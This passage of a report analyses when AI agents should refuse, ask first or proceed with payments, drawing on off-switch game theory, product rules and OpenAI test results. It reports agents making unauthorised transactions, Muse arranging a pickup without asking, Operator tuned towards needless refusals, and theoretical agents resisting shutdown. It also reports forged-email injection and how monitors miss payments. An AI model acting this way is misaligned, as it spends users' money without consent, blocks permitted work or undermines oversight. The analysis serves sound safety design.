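| 20% | 0.21% | 0.21% and 0.47% | 0.47% |
| 10% | 0.41% | Never | 0.41% |

The range in which asking is best shrinks quickly as the tenant becomes less attentive. If the tenant catches only one error in ten, asking is never the best choice. Whether an agent should ask therefore depends heavily on how often real users catch errors. The evidence on this is in a later section.

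The model also supports limits on payment amounts, because the time saved is about the same for a payment of $12 or $12,000, while the possible loss grows with the payment. With a 1 percent chance of error and a tenant who catches 80 percent of errors, the agent should act on payments below about $62, ask first for payments up to about $2,225, and refuse anything larger. Reversibility lowers L, the average loss from an error. If the tenant could recover nine wrong payments in ten, L would fall from $1,200 to $120, and asking would beat acting by only 46 cents.

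The model leaves out several things. A tenant whose agent refuses will pay by hand and might mistype the number, so p should count only the extra risk that comes from using the agent. Losing $1,200 would also be worse for a tenant with $1,300 in the bank than an average in dollars suggests. The biggest problem is probably that p and r are related. A forged email good enough to fool the agent may well fool the tenant too, so the tenant's chance of catching an error could be lowest when an error is most likely.

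### The Off-Switch Game

A well-known theoretical result supports asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a capable agent would let a person switch it off, given that it can't achieve its goal once it is off. In the game, a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants only what is good for the human but, unlike the human, doesn't know the action's value, U.

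If the robot acts, the result is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a perfectly rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. The result is max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average, so

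E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is therefore never worse than the better of acting and stopping. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. In the rent example with a 1 percent chance of error, U is $5 with probability 0.99 and −$1,200 with probability 0.01. Deferring to a tenant who never errs is worth $4.95, compared with −$7.05 for acting and $0 for refusing. The formula for asking gives the same $4.95 when r = 1 and c = 0.

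The result depends on the human's answer containing information about U. If the tenant approved payments by tossing a coin, asking would be worth half of E[U], which is never more than the value of acting or refusing, whichever is higher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare being switched off in this way to being struck by lightning. They also describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has fairly good information about what to do and the child is a poor judge.

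For a human who sometimes errs, they assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is its slope, which measures how closely the human's answers follow the action's value. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is unsure and the human is discerning, but not when the robot has good grounds for its guess and the human often overrules it anyway.

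Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a human errs mostly when little is at stake. The human approves an action of value U with probability π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. This fits payments poorly. With β set to 400, the tenant would approve a $1,200 mistake only about 5 percent of the time, but would reject half of all correct payments because each is worth only $5. Real tenants probably approve almost everything and miss expensive errors, because a wrong account number looks much like a right one.

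Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any pattern of errors, so the human can err at one rate when the action is good and at another when it is bad. If the tenant never rejects a good transfer, the paper's value for waiting equals the formula for asking above, before subtracting c. If the tenant rejected one good transfer in ten, asking would be worth about 50 cents less in the rent example.

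Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that Wängberg and colleagues treat an irrational human as someone trying to make things worse for themselves. They prefer to model a human who can't reliably distinguish between options of nearly equal value. That is more realistic in general, but a tenant comparing two account numbers has a different problem, because the numbers look almost the same even though paying into one account is worth $5 and paying into the other loses $1,200.

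### Objections to deferring

Even a perfectly rational human may not know everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants an agent to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version the deletion code suits. The four combinations are equally likely. Code for 1.0 is worth 3 on a 1.0 computer and −1 on a 2.0 computer. Code for 2.0 is worth 5 on a 2.0 computer, but it crashes a 1.0 computer, which is worth −5.

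If the agent always asks, the person does best by approving on 2.0 and refusing on 1.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the agent asks only about the 2.0 code and runs the 1.0 code, which can do little harm, without asking. So an agent acting in the person's best interest sometimes shouldn't wait for permission.

Similarly, the tenant may see only a box with a name and an amount, while the agent has seen the email that the account number came from. Garber and colleagues show that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, the human can make the decision alone without any loss. A confirmation should therefore at least show the full account number and where the agent found it. But when communication is limited, increasing it can make the best agent defer to the human less often.

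Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the agent may also misunderstand the answer. In Neth's example, an assistant is considering an expensive hotel for its user and thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5. A 2 percent chance of mistaking yes for no and no for yes would reduce the value of asking to about 39.7, less than booking without asking. A button marked "approve" is harder to misread than a chat reply such as "fine, but not from that account".

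Neth adds that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected value. The Off-Switch Game therefore doesn't predict how a product such as Operator will behave. It's more useful to the people who write the product's rules.

The game, which is based on the framework of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also assumes that the agent asks only once and that asking has no downside. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a household robot that would be safe but practically useless, because it asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion.

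Another problem arises when the robot can make repeated proposals. Suppose it has 100 turns, and the human responds to its first proposal by telling it to shut off. A robot designed to maximise value has an incentive to stay on and propose something else. The post's remedy is a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the session. A payment screen can do the same with separate buttons for "don't make this payment" and "stop the whole task".

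The objection that matters most for refusal is that the agent's own beliefs may be wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates the requirement that the agent be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when it isn't, using an example in which one agent in ten has a sign error in its picture of what the human values. The error leads to a loss of 50 in 5 percent of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, while the most the human can gain is 2. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it, because the faulty agent sees no reason to. If the designers hard-code the agent to obey, the human can gain an average of 0.9.

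Even the hard-coded switch fails if the agent bypasses the point where it operates. Still, Carey argues that it is better to depend on one small, verified piece of software than on all of the agent's beliefs being correct.

In the tenant's case, the agent can't rely only on its own estimate of p to decide whether to ask. An agent fooled by a forged email might put the chance of error at one in ten thousand. It would then apply the model above correctly and pay immediately.

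### Putting the rule into force

A developer can train the model to follow the rule. In a test of 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92 percent of the cases where it should have. A trained model can recognise a payment on a website that its developers have never seen, which a fixed list can't do. But it may miss one, for instance if the button that sends the money is labelled only "continue".

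Training can make a model too cautious as well. OpenAI deliberately tuned Operator's first release towards refusing. On a standard test of how well chatbots avoid needless refusals, Operator scored 55 percent, against 90 percent for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. Correcting a mistake in a trained rule also generally requires retraining the model.

Before GPT-5.4 in March 2026, OpenAI's models had a single confirmation policy trained into them, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to follow a written policy in the system message, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation, so OpenAI can change the policy quickly if it finds a problem. Developers who build products on the model can add their own policy, for example requiring it to ask before every payment or only before payments to new payees. OpenAI said that it could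 also let users adjust the policy, for example to make it stricter, but it did not launch this at the time.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.4 scored 1.00 for asking before financial transactions and 0.94 for asking in general. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gives the same two scores for GPT-5.5. Because the scores are rounded, a model with a 1.00 could still have failed once in a few hundred cases. The scores also don't measure how often a model asks needlessly, which OpenAI has started to track separately.

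A written policy works only if the model interprets it correctly and follows it. A policy in the system message is probably less likely to be lost than the instruction that OpenClaw lost from Summer Yue's chat, because a harness normally resends the system message each time it calls the model. But a developer who wants fewer interruptions can write a looser policy, and the tenant may never see it.

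OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, includes a sample policy with three levels. The user has to take over for the final step of changing a password. The agent has to ask immediately before deleting data or confirming a financial transaction. Permission in the user's original request can be enough for logging in to a site or uploading a file. By contrast, OpenAI had told its own agent, Operator, to refuse banking transactions.

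Under the policy, the agent should also do as much safe work as it can and ask only when the next action carries a risk. But it needs permission before typing sensitive data, including financial information, into a form, because typing the data already counts as sharing it. Only the user's own instructions count as permission. If the tenant writes "pay the rent, the details are in the lease", the agent can take the account number from the lease, but a request there for an extra $300 doesn't authorise the agent to pay it.

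Monitors are separate programs, often models themselves, that watch the run and can pause it. Operator had one that looked for prompt injection. It didn't depend on the agent recognising its own mistake. After testers found new attacks, OpenAI raised the share of injections it caught from 79 to 99 percent in a day. But a monitor can miss a payment that looks ordinary, such as one to a fraudulent landlord whose details the tenant supplied. It can also pause the agent when nothing is wrong. Operator's monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. If false alarms were independent, a rent payment that took 40 screens would have about a 13 percent chance of at least one. In practice they probably cluster on certain pages, so fewer payments would be interrupted.

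Finally, the harness can block websites. OpenAI kept Operator away from sites that could enable activities its policies prohibit. OpenAI also advises developers to list the sites and actions their agent may use and block everything else. A block on the bank's website holds even if an attacker completely controls the model. But the tenant could then no longer use the agent to look up a balance, and the agent could still send money through an online shop or payment app that the developer did not think to block. The harness could instead allow the bank's website and block only the submit button, but it would then have to recognise that button on every bank's site.

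Layers are most useful when they fail in different situations. Operator's recall was 94 percent for refusals and 92 percent for confirmations. If its failures were independent, only about 0.5 percent of forbidden transfers would get past both (0.06 × 0.08). But the same model produces both behaviours, so a page that hides that a click sends money could make both fail, and the true figure may be closer to 6 percent. A monitor or a blocked site adds more protection than another behaviour trained into the same model.

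### A fixed ban or case-by-case judgement

A fixed ban on transfers doesn't require anyone to estimate p or r. Users know what to expect, and testers can check the ban with a list of requests. A persuasive email can't change the rule, although it may cause a model to miss that the rule applies. The drawback is that the agent refuses both the tenant's tenth payment to the same landlord and a first payment to a stranger.

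Suppose that 95 percent of requests for a $1,200 transfer are ordinary, with a 0.1 percent chance of error, and 5 percent are dangerous, with a 20 percent chance of error. The tenant catches half of the errors. With the earlier figures for B and c, asking gains about $3.90 on average for an ordinary request and loses about $116.50 for a dangerous one. An agent that always asks therefore loses an average of $2.13 per request, so a ban is better. An agent that could perfectly distinguish the two kinds, asking about ordinary requests and refusing dangerous ones, would gain an average of $3.70 per request. An agent that never refused an ordinary request would have to recognise and refuse a little over a third of the dangerous ones to do better than the ban.

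Whether an agent should judge each transfer request or be banned from making transfers depends mostly on whether it can spot the dangerous requests. Useful warning signs include a new payee, an unusually large amount and an account number that has just changed. But fraudsters try to make their requests look ordinary, so a detection rate measured on honest mistakes may not hold for fraud.

A developer can combine the two approaches by having software outside the model check facts it can verify, such as whether the tenant has paid the payee before and whether the amount is below a limit the tenant chose. The model could still ask or refuse when something looked wrong, but it could not approve a payment that the software had ruled out. If a forged email persuaded the model that a new account number was safe, the software would still block the payment because the tenant had never paid that account.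 This works only if the agent can't change the limit or the list of approved payees.

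## Which money movements do today's consumer agents refuse?

As of November 2026, OpenAI's and Meta's agents prepare the order at an online checkout and ask for approval before paying. It is much harder to find out what either agent does with a bank transfer. OpenAI wrote its clearest refusals for Operator and ChatGPT agent, two products it has since withdrawn.

The table shows how each product treats requests to buy something, pay a bill, transfer money or trade shares. Where a product's treatment of a request is not established, the product might refuse it, ask about it or carry it out.

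| Product and date of the rule | Refuses | Asks first | Hands over to the user | Does without asking again | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025, withdrawn) | Account transfers | Purchases | Logins | Browsing, preparing an order | Bills, trades |
| ChatGPT's finance feature (May 2026) | Has no means of moving money | Nothing to ask about | Every payment | Reading balances and transactions | – |
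| ChatGPT Work's cloud browser (November 2026) | Not established | Payments and bookings | Logins, and steps it can't complete | Comparing offers, filling in forms | Transfers, trades |
| OpenAI's dots (September 2026) | Not established | Spending the user hasn't sufficiently approved | Not established | Recurring work within its permissions | Transfers, trades |
| Meta's Muse (November 2026) | Not established | Each purchase | The browser, whenever the user wants it | Comparing items, preparing an order | Bills, transfers, trades |
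| Anthropic's Claude in Chrome (July 2026) | Not established | Whatever Claude judges to need approval, or every action in manual mode | Not established | Actions that pass Claude's own screening | All four requests |
| Google's Gemini agents (November 2026) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Reading Google Wallet, in Search | All four requests |
| Perplexity's Comet and Microsoft's Copilot (November 2026) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | All four requests |

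### How OpenAI's rule has moved

Operator refused banking transactions from its release in January 2025. When ChatGPT agent replaced it that July, OpenAI kept the refusal but worded it more narrowly, training the new agent not to assist with "certain financial activities with elevated consequences, such as making financial account transfers". The agent could still complete a purchase once the user had confirmed it. The rule applied regardless of the amount, so the agent could buy a $2,000 laptop but was supposed to refuse a $20 transfer.

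Since GPT-5.4, in March 2026, OpenAI's models have followed written confirmation policies. OpenAI's sample policy for developers has the agent ask before making a financial transaction. This suggests that the underlying model doesn't refuse every transfer, but the sample is for other companies' products, so it doesn't show what ChatGPT does.

The finance feature that OpenAI previewed in May 2026 is read-only, so the question of which transfers to refuse doesn't arise. Read access is enough for much of what people want from it. Blogshop's *ChatGPT Can Now Connect To Your Bank Account* cites OpenAI's figure that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT for help with matters such as budgeting and investment strategy, none of which requires permission to make payments.

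The feature also hides full account numbers from ChatGPT. This matters because, in the United States, a company can attempt to debit an account with little more than its account number and the bank's routing number. A model that could read both might pass them to a fraudster, who could then take money without the agent making a payment.

In July 2026, OpenAI began to roll out ChatGPT Work, which does longer tasks and has its own browser on a computer in the cloud. According to the July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the first version of this browser worked only on public pages. It did not accept passwords, sign in to websites or complete payments, and the task stopped if a site required one of those steps. The tenant's request to pay rent would therefore also have failed here, stopping at the bank's login page even if the model had not refused it.

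That limit lasted only a few months. According to the version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* current in November, the browser pauses at a login page and shows the user a secure form. The user types the password and any security code, which go directly to the remote browser and are not visible to the model. The agent then continues in the logged-in session. It asks for confirmation in the chat before it makes a payment, confirms a booking or takes another step that is hard to reverse.

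The supervision requirement has also changed. ChatGPT agent paused on a bank's website when nobody was watching, though OpenAI said it might revisit this watch mode after launch. The cloud browser keeps working after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone, and pauses when it needs information, a login or a confirmation.

### Does the refusal still stand?

Whether OpenAI's newer agents still refuse transfers is not established, either for the GPT-6 models in general or for dots.

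OpenAI appears to have moved from refusing bank transfers to asking users to confirm them. The cloud browser's rule lists "making a payment" as an action to confirm, with no exception for payments from a bank account. OpenAI also trains GPT-6 Astra to follow a confirmation policy that covers purchases. In the accompanying tests, OpenAI counts an *unauthorised* transaction as a failure, whereas under the 2025 rule a transfer was a failure even if the user had authorised it.

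OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may restrict an action in the cloud browser, and that users may have to complete the final step themselves. This is some evidence that ChatGPT refuses transfers, but many other restrictions would also fit the warning. A model's training can also lead it to refuse tasks that no help page lists.

The agent seems more likely to have changed from refusing to asking, but a tenant shouldn't count on it to do either. Someone who wants to keep the agent away from a bank can block the bank's address in the cloud browser's settings. This block overrides the general setting for website access. The settings also include an option to allow every website, which OpenAI advises against.

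Dots have more safeguards around spending, partly because they work when nobody is watching. OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for them and gave it higher priority than the equivalent policy has in Codex, its coding agent. The higher priority helps if a user tries to switch off the confirmation questions. After updating the policy, OpenAI reported that the problems found in early testing had been mitigated in the scenarios it tried, including ones where dots had been told never to ask permission and to work entirely on their own.

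The second model that reviews a dot's actions should also block the dot from spending money or entering into agreements without sufficient approval. OpenAI found the reviewing model slightly weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action, which could easily happen with rent. A tenant who wrote "sort out the flat" in March might or might not have meant the dot to pay the deposit in April.

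All of this shows that OpenAI expects dots to be able to spend money, but not what a dot would do with a bank transfer that its user had clearly approved, which is the case the old refusal covered.

### What Muse may do with money

Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026 and in the United Kingdom that November. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent runs on a dedicated computer with its own browser, and users decide how much access to give it. Like a dot, it can work for days on a task such as finding a birthday present.

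Muse needs a separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method, as GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports from Meta's announcement. The user can also open a view of the browser, take it over or stop the task.

The approval is tied to the means of payment. Muse can pay with Link, a wallet run by the payments company Stripe. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link, Stripe lets Muse use the user's saved payment method. For other shops, Link issues a virtual card that works once and only for the approved purchase. If the user approves $80 for shoes, the agent can't use that card to buy a second pair, and it never sees the number of the user's real card.

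The card does not protect the user from an order that was already wrong when they approved it. GeekRadar points out that shoes in the wrong size can still have the correct price, so the total looks plausible. According to Meta (2026), Link's purchase protections apply to Muse and include lost or damaged items and returns. These would help with the shoes, but not with rent paid to the wrong person, because the rent is not a damaged item or something the user can return.

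Meta's rule on transfers is less clear. Muse can connect to bank accounts through Plaid, which ChatGPT also uses. *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse* (McGuirk, 2026) lists guidance, setting financial goals and helping users "take action" among the purposes of the connection. That phrase could mean anything from cancelling a subscription to moving savings, but for customers of some large banks it can't include transfers. JPMorgan Chase, for example, lets outside agents read balances through a connector such as Plaid but not send money or pay bills, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026).

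That leaves the login route, for which a brokerage has provided some evidence. Rick Wurster, chief executive of Charles Schwab, said that his firm was blocking unauthorised agents, including Muse, from moving clients' money. Digital Trends reports that his weekly figures showed ten to twenty such blocks for the major agents. Muse presumably does not refuse every transfer, because otherwise Schwab would have had nothing from it to block.

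This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the count covers several agents and Wurster did not give a separate number for Muse. A firm's security software may also block an agent as soon as it detects one in an account, before the agent has tried to move anything. The count still makes a strict, reliable refusal hard to believe, but it doesn't show whether Muse asked its users first.

A case from Toronto shows another gap in rules that require approval for particular actions. Matt Robb was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and had given Muse standing permission to reply to messages. In late September, Muse arranged for a buyer to collect the keyboard from Robb's building while Robb was out, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without it. Robb had expected Muse to ask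 him again before anyone came.

Nobody lost money, but the same thing could happen with a payment. Suppose a tenant lets an agent answer the landlord's messages, and the landlord asks, "Shall I take the extra $300 for cleaning with this month's rent?" If the landlord already has permission to debit the tenant's account, a reply of "yes, that's fine" could cost the tenant $300. The agent would not have opened a checkout or a bank's website, so a rule about purchases might not apply.

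Muse's users can let it read their email without letting it send any. Even read-only access can matter, because some banks send login codes by email. An agent with the customer's bank password and access to the inbox may be able to complete a login that was meant to require the customer.

### Claude, Gemini, Comet and Copilot

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model operate websites. Its side panel starts in a mode called "Automatically approve". Anthropic says that in this mode Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when one needs the user's approval. Users can instead choose to approve every action manually.

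In manual mode, the tenant would be asked to approve the click that sends the $1,200 rent, but only after approving dozens of harmless clicks. In the default mode, the tenant would be asked only if Claude recognised what the click did. Anthropic advises users always to confirm before Claude handles sensitive or high-risk tasks, but this advice doesn't establish whether Claude would refuse a transfer, ask about it or proceed.

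Google is adding access to payment information in stages. According to another GeekRadar headline from November 2026, Google Search can read a user's Google Wallet, but paying still takes a separate step. Gemini can telephone restaurants after the user approves a brief that limits what it may agree to. Restaurants sometimes ask for a deposit, so approving the brief amounts to giving permission in advance. Neither feature involves an agent operating a bank's website, and it is not established how Google's agents treat bills, transfers or share orders.

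The same is true of all four requests for Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, and for Microsoft's Copilot. A shop may also block Comet before any rule of Perplexity's applies. National Law Review reports that Amazon has sent Perplexity enforcement demands over Comet and uses technical blocks against Muse. To a user, a blocked agent can look much like one that has refused, but another website may let it in.

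### Why companies move the line

Companies explain these changes partly by pointing to better safeguards. When the cloud browser gained the ability to log in, Notebookcheck noted that OpenAI had said shortly before, in its documentation, that it couldn't. The new version protects the password with the secure form and a separate model that checks each login request for signs of phishing. But once the tenant is logged in, an agent doesn't need the password to send $1,200, and the main safeguard is then the request for confirmation.

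Better models are another reason to relax a rule. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is much less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to make unauthorised transactions in tests. That weakens the case for refusals meant to catch the model's own mistakes. It does little to protect the tenant whose landlord is a fraud, because a more accurate agent would still send the money to the fraudster.

Convenience is another reason to let agents take some steps without asking, since an agent that asked about every step would save its user little work. Meta designed Muse to require approval for more sensitive actions and to let lower-risk tasks proceed if the user has already authorised them, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). But somebody has to decide which actions are sensitive, and in the Toronto case the company's settings didn't match what the seller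 of the keyboard expected.

Some changes have little to do with safety. In March 2026, OpenAI retired Instant Checkout, which let users press "Buy" and confirm an order without leaving the conversation. The American Bazaar reports that errors were common and that few merchants adopted the feature because of the fee OpenAI charged them. OpenAI has since agreed with Visa to let users link their cards to ChatGPT. Under the agreement, OpenAI will provide the technology agents use to choose and start purchases, and Visa will authorise the payments.

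Companies may have let agents make purchases much sooner than transfers partly because transfers would expose the companies to more risk and probably earn them less. A purchase involves a merchant who might pay a fee, a card network that checks the payment and rules for disputes. A transfer to a landlord usually has none of these. The companies' products are consistent with this explanation, but no company has given it as its reason.

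Wurster objected to outside agents because neither Schwab nor the client can control them and nobody knows who would be liable. His objection is more to other companies' agents than to software that moves money. JPMorgan Chase keeps outside agents from making payments, but it is piloting its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to earn more interest, The Paypers reports.

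### Refusing a transfer and being unable to make one

ChatGPT agent could have sent the tenant's rent, but OpenAI trained it not to. ChatGPT's finance feature has no way to send it. With either one, the tenant ordinarily has to make the payment by hand, but the two differ when something goes wrong.

A trained refusal works most of the time, but ChatGPT agent let some forbidden requests through in OpenAI's tests. The finance feature's limit would hold even if OpenAI replaced the model with a worse one.

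Removing a capability often removes useful functions too. When the cloud browser couldn't log in anywhere, it also couldn't compare the plans in a customer's utility account, which OpenAI now gives as an example of what the browser is for. The read-only connection avoids this problem because Plaid can share a balance without giving access to the money. Whoever has an ordinary bank login can usually both see the balance and spend it.

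A missing capability also protects the user only within the feature that lacks it. Suppose the tenant connects a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature and is reassured to learn that ChatGPT can't move money. A week later, the tenant asks ChatGPT Work to download a statement and logs in to the same bank through the cloud browser. The finance feature is still read-only, but the browser is now logged in to a website with a payment form. The tenant could easily assume that the finance feature's limit applies to all of ChatGPT.

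OpenAI keeps the cloud browser signed in after a task ends, until the login expires, so that users don't have to sign in each time. A user who lets the agent fetch one bank statement may therefore leave it able to reach the payment form a week later, during an unrelated task. Users can prevent this by clearing the site's data in the settings after each visit, but it is more convenient not to.

Limits on capability are easier for users to check than trained refusals, though they can change quickly. In July, users could read that the cloud browser couldn't log in or make payments, which meant it couldn't pay their rent. That had changed by November, and OpenAI published the change on a public page. If a company drops a refusal from a model's training, there may be no setting or notice that shows this. The first sign might be an agent that asks "Shall I send $1,200 to this account?" when its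 predecessor would have refused.

The single-use card is a compromise between the two. Muse can spend money with it and finish the job, but Link's system enforces the limit even if the model has completely misunderstood the task. A comparable arrangement for rent would let the agent pay $1,200, once, to one account that the tenant had checked, whereas a bank login gives it access to the whole account.

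Websites could offer narrower access themselves. OpenAI's desktop app supports site tools, which are functions that a website makes available to an agent so that it doesn't have to click through pages. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes them as subject to the same confirmation requirements as other browser tasks, and warns that they may expose functions that the web page itself doesn't have. If a bank offered a tool for reading balances but none for payments, the tenant's agent could check whether last month's rent went out but couldn't send this month's. Digital Trends reports that Schwab is planning similar connections. The arrangement works only if the agent can't also log in to the bank's website with the tenant's password.

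## How often do agents get ordinary and mistaken requests right?

In tests without an attacker, OpenAI's agents refused 89 to 98 percent of the high-risk financial tasks that their rules forbade, and asked before nearly every payment that needed the user's approval. They did worse when the instructions were ambiguous. OpenAI designed and ran most of these tests itself. The scores for refusing and asking don't measure whether an agent would notice a mistake in the tenant's own instructions, such as an extra zero.

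### Refusing transfers

In January 2025, OpenAI tested Operator on artificially generated requests for high-risk tasks, including banking transactions and high-stakes decisions. Operator refused 94 percent of the requests.

In July 2025, OpenAI published results from a test that covered only high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts. The original Operator, based on GPT-4o, refused 92 percent of the tasks. A later version, based on the reasoning model o3, refused 98 percent. ChatGPT agent refused 89 percent.

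When the score fell from 98 to 89 percent, the number of forbidden tasks that got through rose from 2 in 100 to 11 in 100, more than five times as many. OpenAI did not explain the fall or publish the number of tasks. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall this large with 100 tasks, but it could more plausibly do so with 50. The gap between 89 and 92 percent could easily be due to chance in either case.

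Operator scored 94 percent in January and 92 percent in July, but on different tests, so the lower score doesn't show that it got worse. The January test mixed banking with other high-stakes decisions, so Operator could have scored 94 percent overall while doing worse on transfers.

Some other scores are easy to mistake for rates of refusing transfers. In a report on the o3 version of Operator, OpenAI (2025) gives refusal rates for "prohibited financial activities" of 97 percent for the original and 100 percent for the new version. That category covers trade in regulated goods. ChatGPT agent scored 97 percent for "disallowed financial activities" on a test of tasks such as gambling.

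A refusal rate also describes a single request, but a tenant whose agent refuses may ask again in different words. As with repeated attacks, each attempt raises the chance that a transfer goes through. With a failure rate of 11 percent, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 30 percent of the time. With a rate of 2 percent, that would fall to about 6 percent. The real figures may be lower, since the agent may remember that it has just refused.

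Real requests for transfers may also be harder to recognise than artificial ones. A user might write "Sort out the rent" rather than "Transfer $1,200 from my current account to this account number", and the agent may only discover that the task needs a transfer when it reaches the landlord's instructions, twenty steps in.

### Asking before payments

An agent that replies "Shall I send $1,200 to this account?" fails a test of refusals but passes a test of confirmations, so a model's score on one is a poor predictor of its score on the other. A dash in the table means OpenAI did not publish a score.

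| Test | Correct response | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk tasks, including banking (January 2025) | Refuse | 94% | – | – |
| High-stakes financial tasks (July 2025) | Refuse | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Risky actions of 20 kinds (January and May 2025) | Ask | 92% | 94% | – |
| Risky actions (July 2025) | Ask | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Financial transactions only | Ask | – | 100% | 100% |

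Both versions of Operator scored between one and two points lower for asking in July than they had before. The test or the scoring may have changed, or the scores may vary from run to run. ChatGPT agent's 91.0 percent is too close to the other two scores to show a real difference. OpenAI also considered that score an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation.

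ChatGPT agent's perfect scores for confirming financial transactions probably cover purchases and other payments that its rules allowed, since it was supposed to refuse account transfers. OpenAI did not report what happened in the 11 percent of high-stakes financial tasks that the agent failed to refuse. If the agent asked for confirmation each time, the user could still have stopped the payment.

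Newer models score about the same as older ones. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 all scored 1.00 in OpenAI's test of asking before financial transactions, and the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.99, so the test can no longer show which model is safest. Scores for confirmations in general ranged from 0.91 to 0.94, with no clear improvement from one model to the next. GPT-5.5 scored 0.98 for asking before high-stakes communication, slightly below its predecessor's 1.00.

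### What a perfect score proves

An agent that passes every trial may still fail sometimes, and the number of trials limits how often. Let *p* be the agent's true failure rate. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

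Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

When an agent completes every trial without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is the rate above which a perfect score would happen less than one time in twenty. The bound is about 10 percent after 30 trials without a failure, 1 percent after 300, and 0.1 percent after 3,000.

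The o3 version of Operator asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in its test. OpenAI had used the same test for the original Operator, with 607 tasks in 20 categories. If OpenAI divided the tasks evenly, about 30 were financial transactions. An agent that fails to ask before one payment in ten could still get a perfect score on that many.

In a much smaller test, OpenAI tried ChatGPT agent by hand on eight tasks with a high risk of accidentally sharing sensitive data, and it passed all eight. With so few trials, the exact 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is still about 31 percent.

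A low failure rate can still mean many failures when many people use agents. If a million people each had an agent make one payment a month, a 1 percent failure rate would mean 10,000 unapproved payments a month.

An agent that doesn't ask has to meet an even stricter bound. In the earlier example of a $1,200 rent payment, acting without asking was the best choice only if fewer than about 0.05 percent of transfers went wrong, assuming the tenant would catch 80 percent of errors when asked. To show that its error rate is that low, an agent would have to make about 6,000 test payments without a mistake.

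All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty versions of the same online checkout are closer to one trial repeated thirty times. Even if the agent passes every one, we learn little about how it would handle a bank's website where the final button says "continue".

### Ambiguous instructions

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, on deliberately hard tasks in realistic versions of workplace software, including email, messaging, web browsing and sales applications. The tasks involved ambiguous instructions, items that looked alike and complicated permissions, but each could be done safely.

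OpenAI counted how often each model caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised transaction. It tested them with and without the written confirmation policy, which users get by default.

| Model | Unauthorised transactions without the policy | Unauthorised transactions with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
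| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Without the policy, the rate fell from 38.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. With the policy, it fell from 7.4 to 4.3 percent, a much smaller gain for users. The policy alone cut Sol's rate by about four fifths. Terra, an older model, did slightly better with the policy than Astra did without it.

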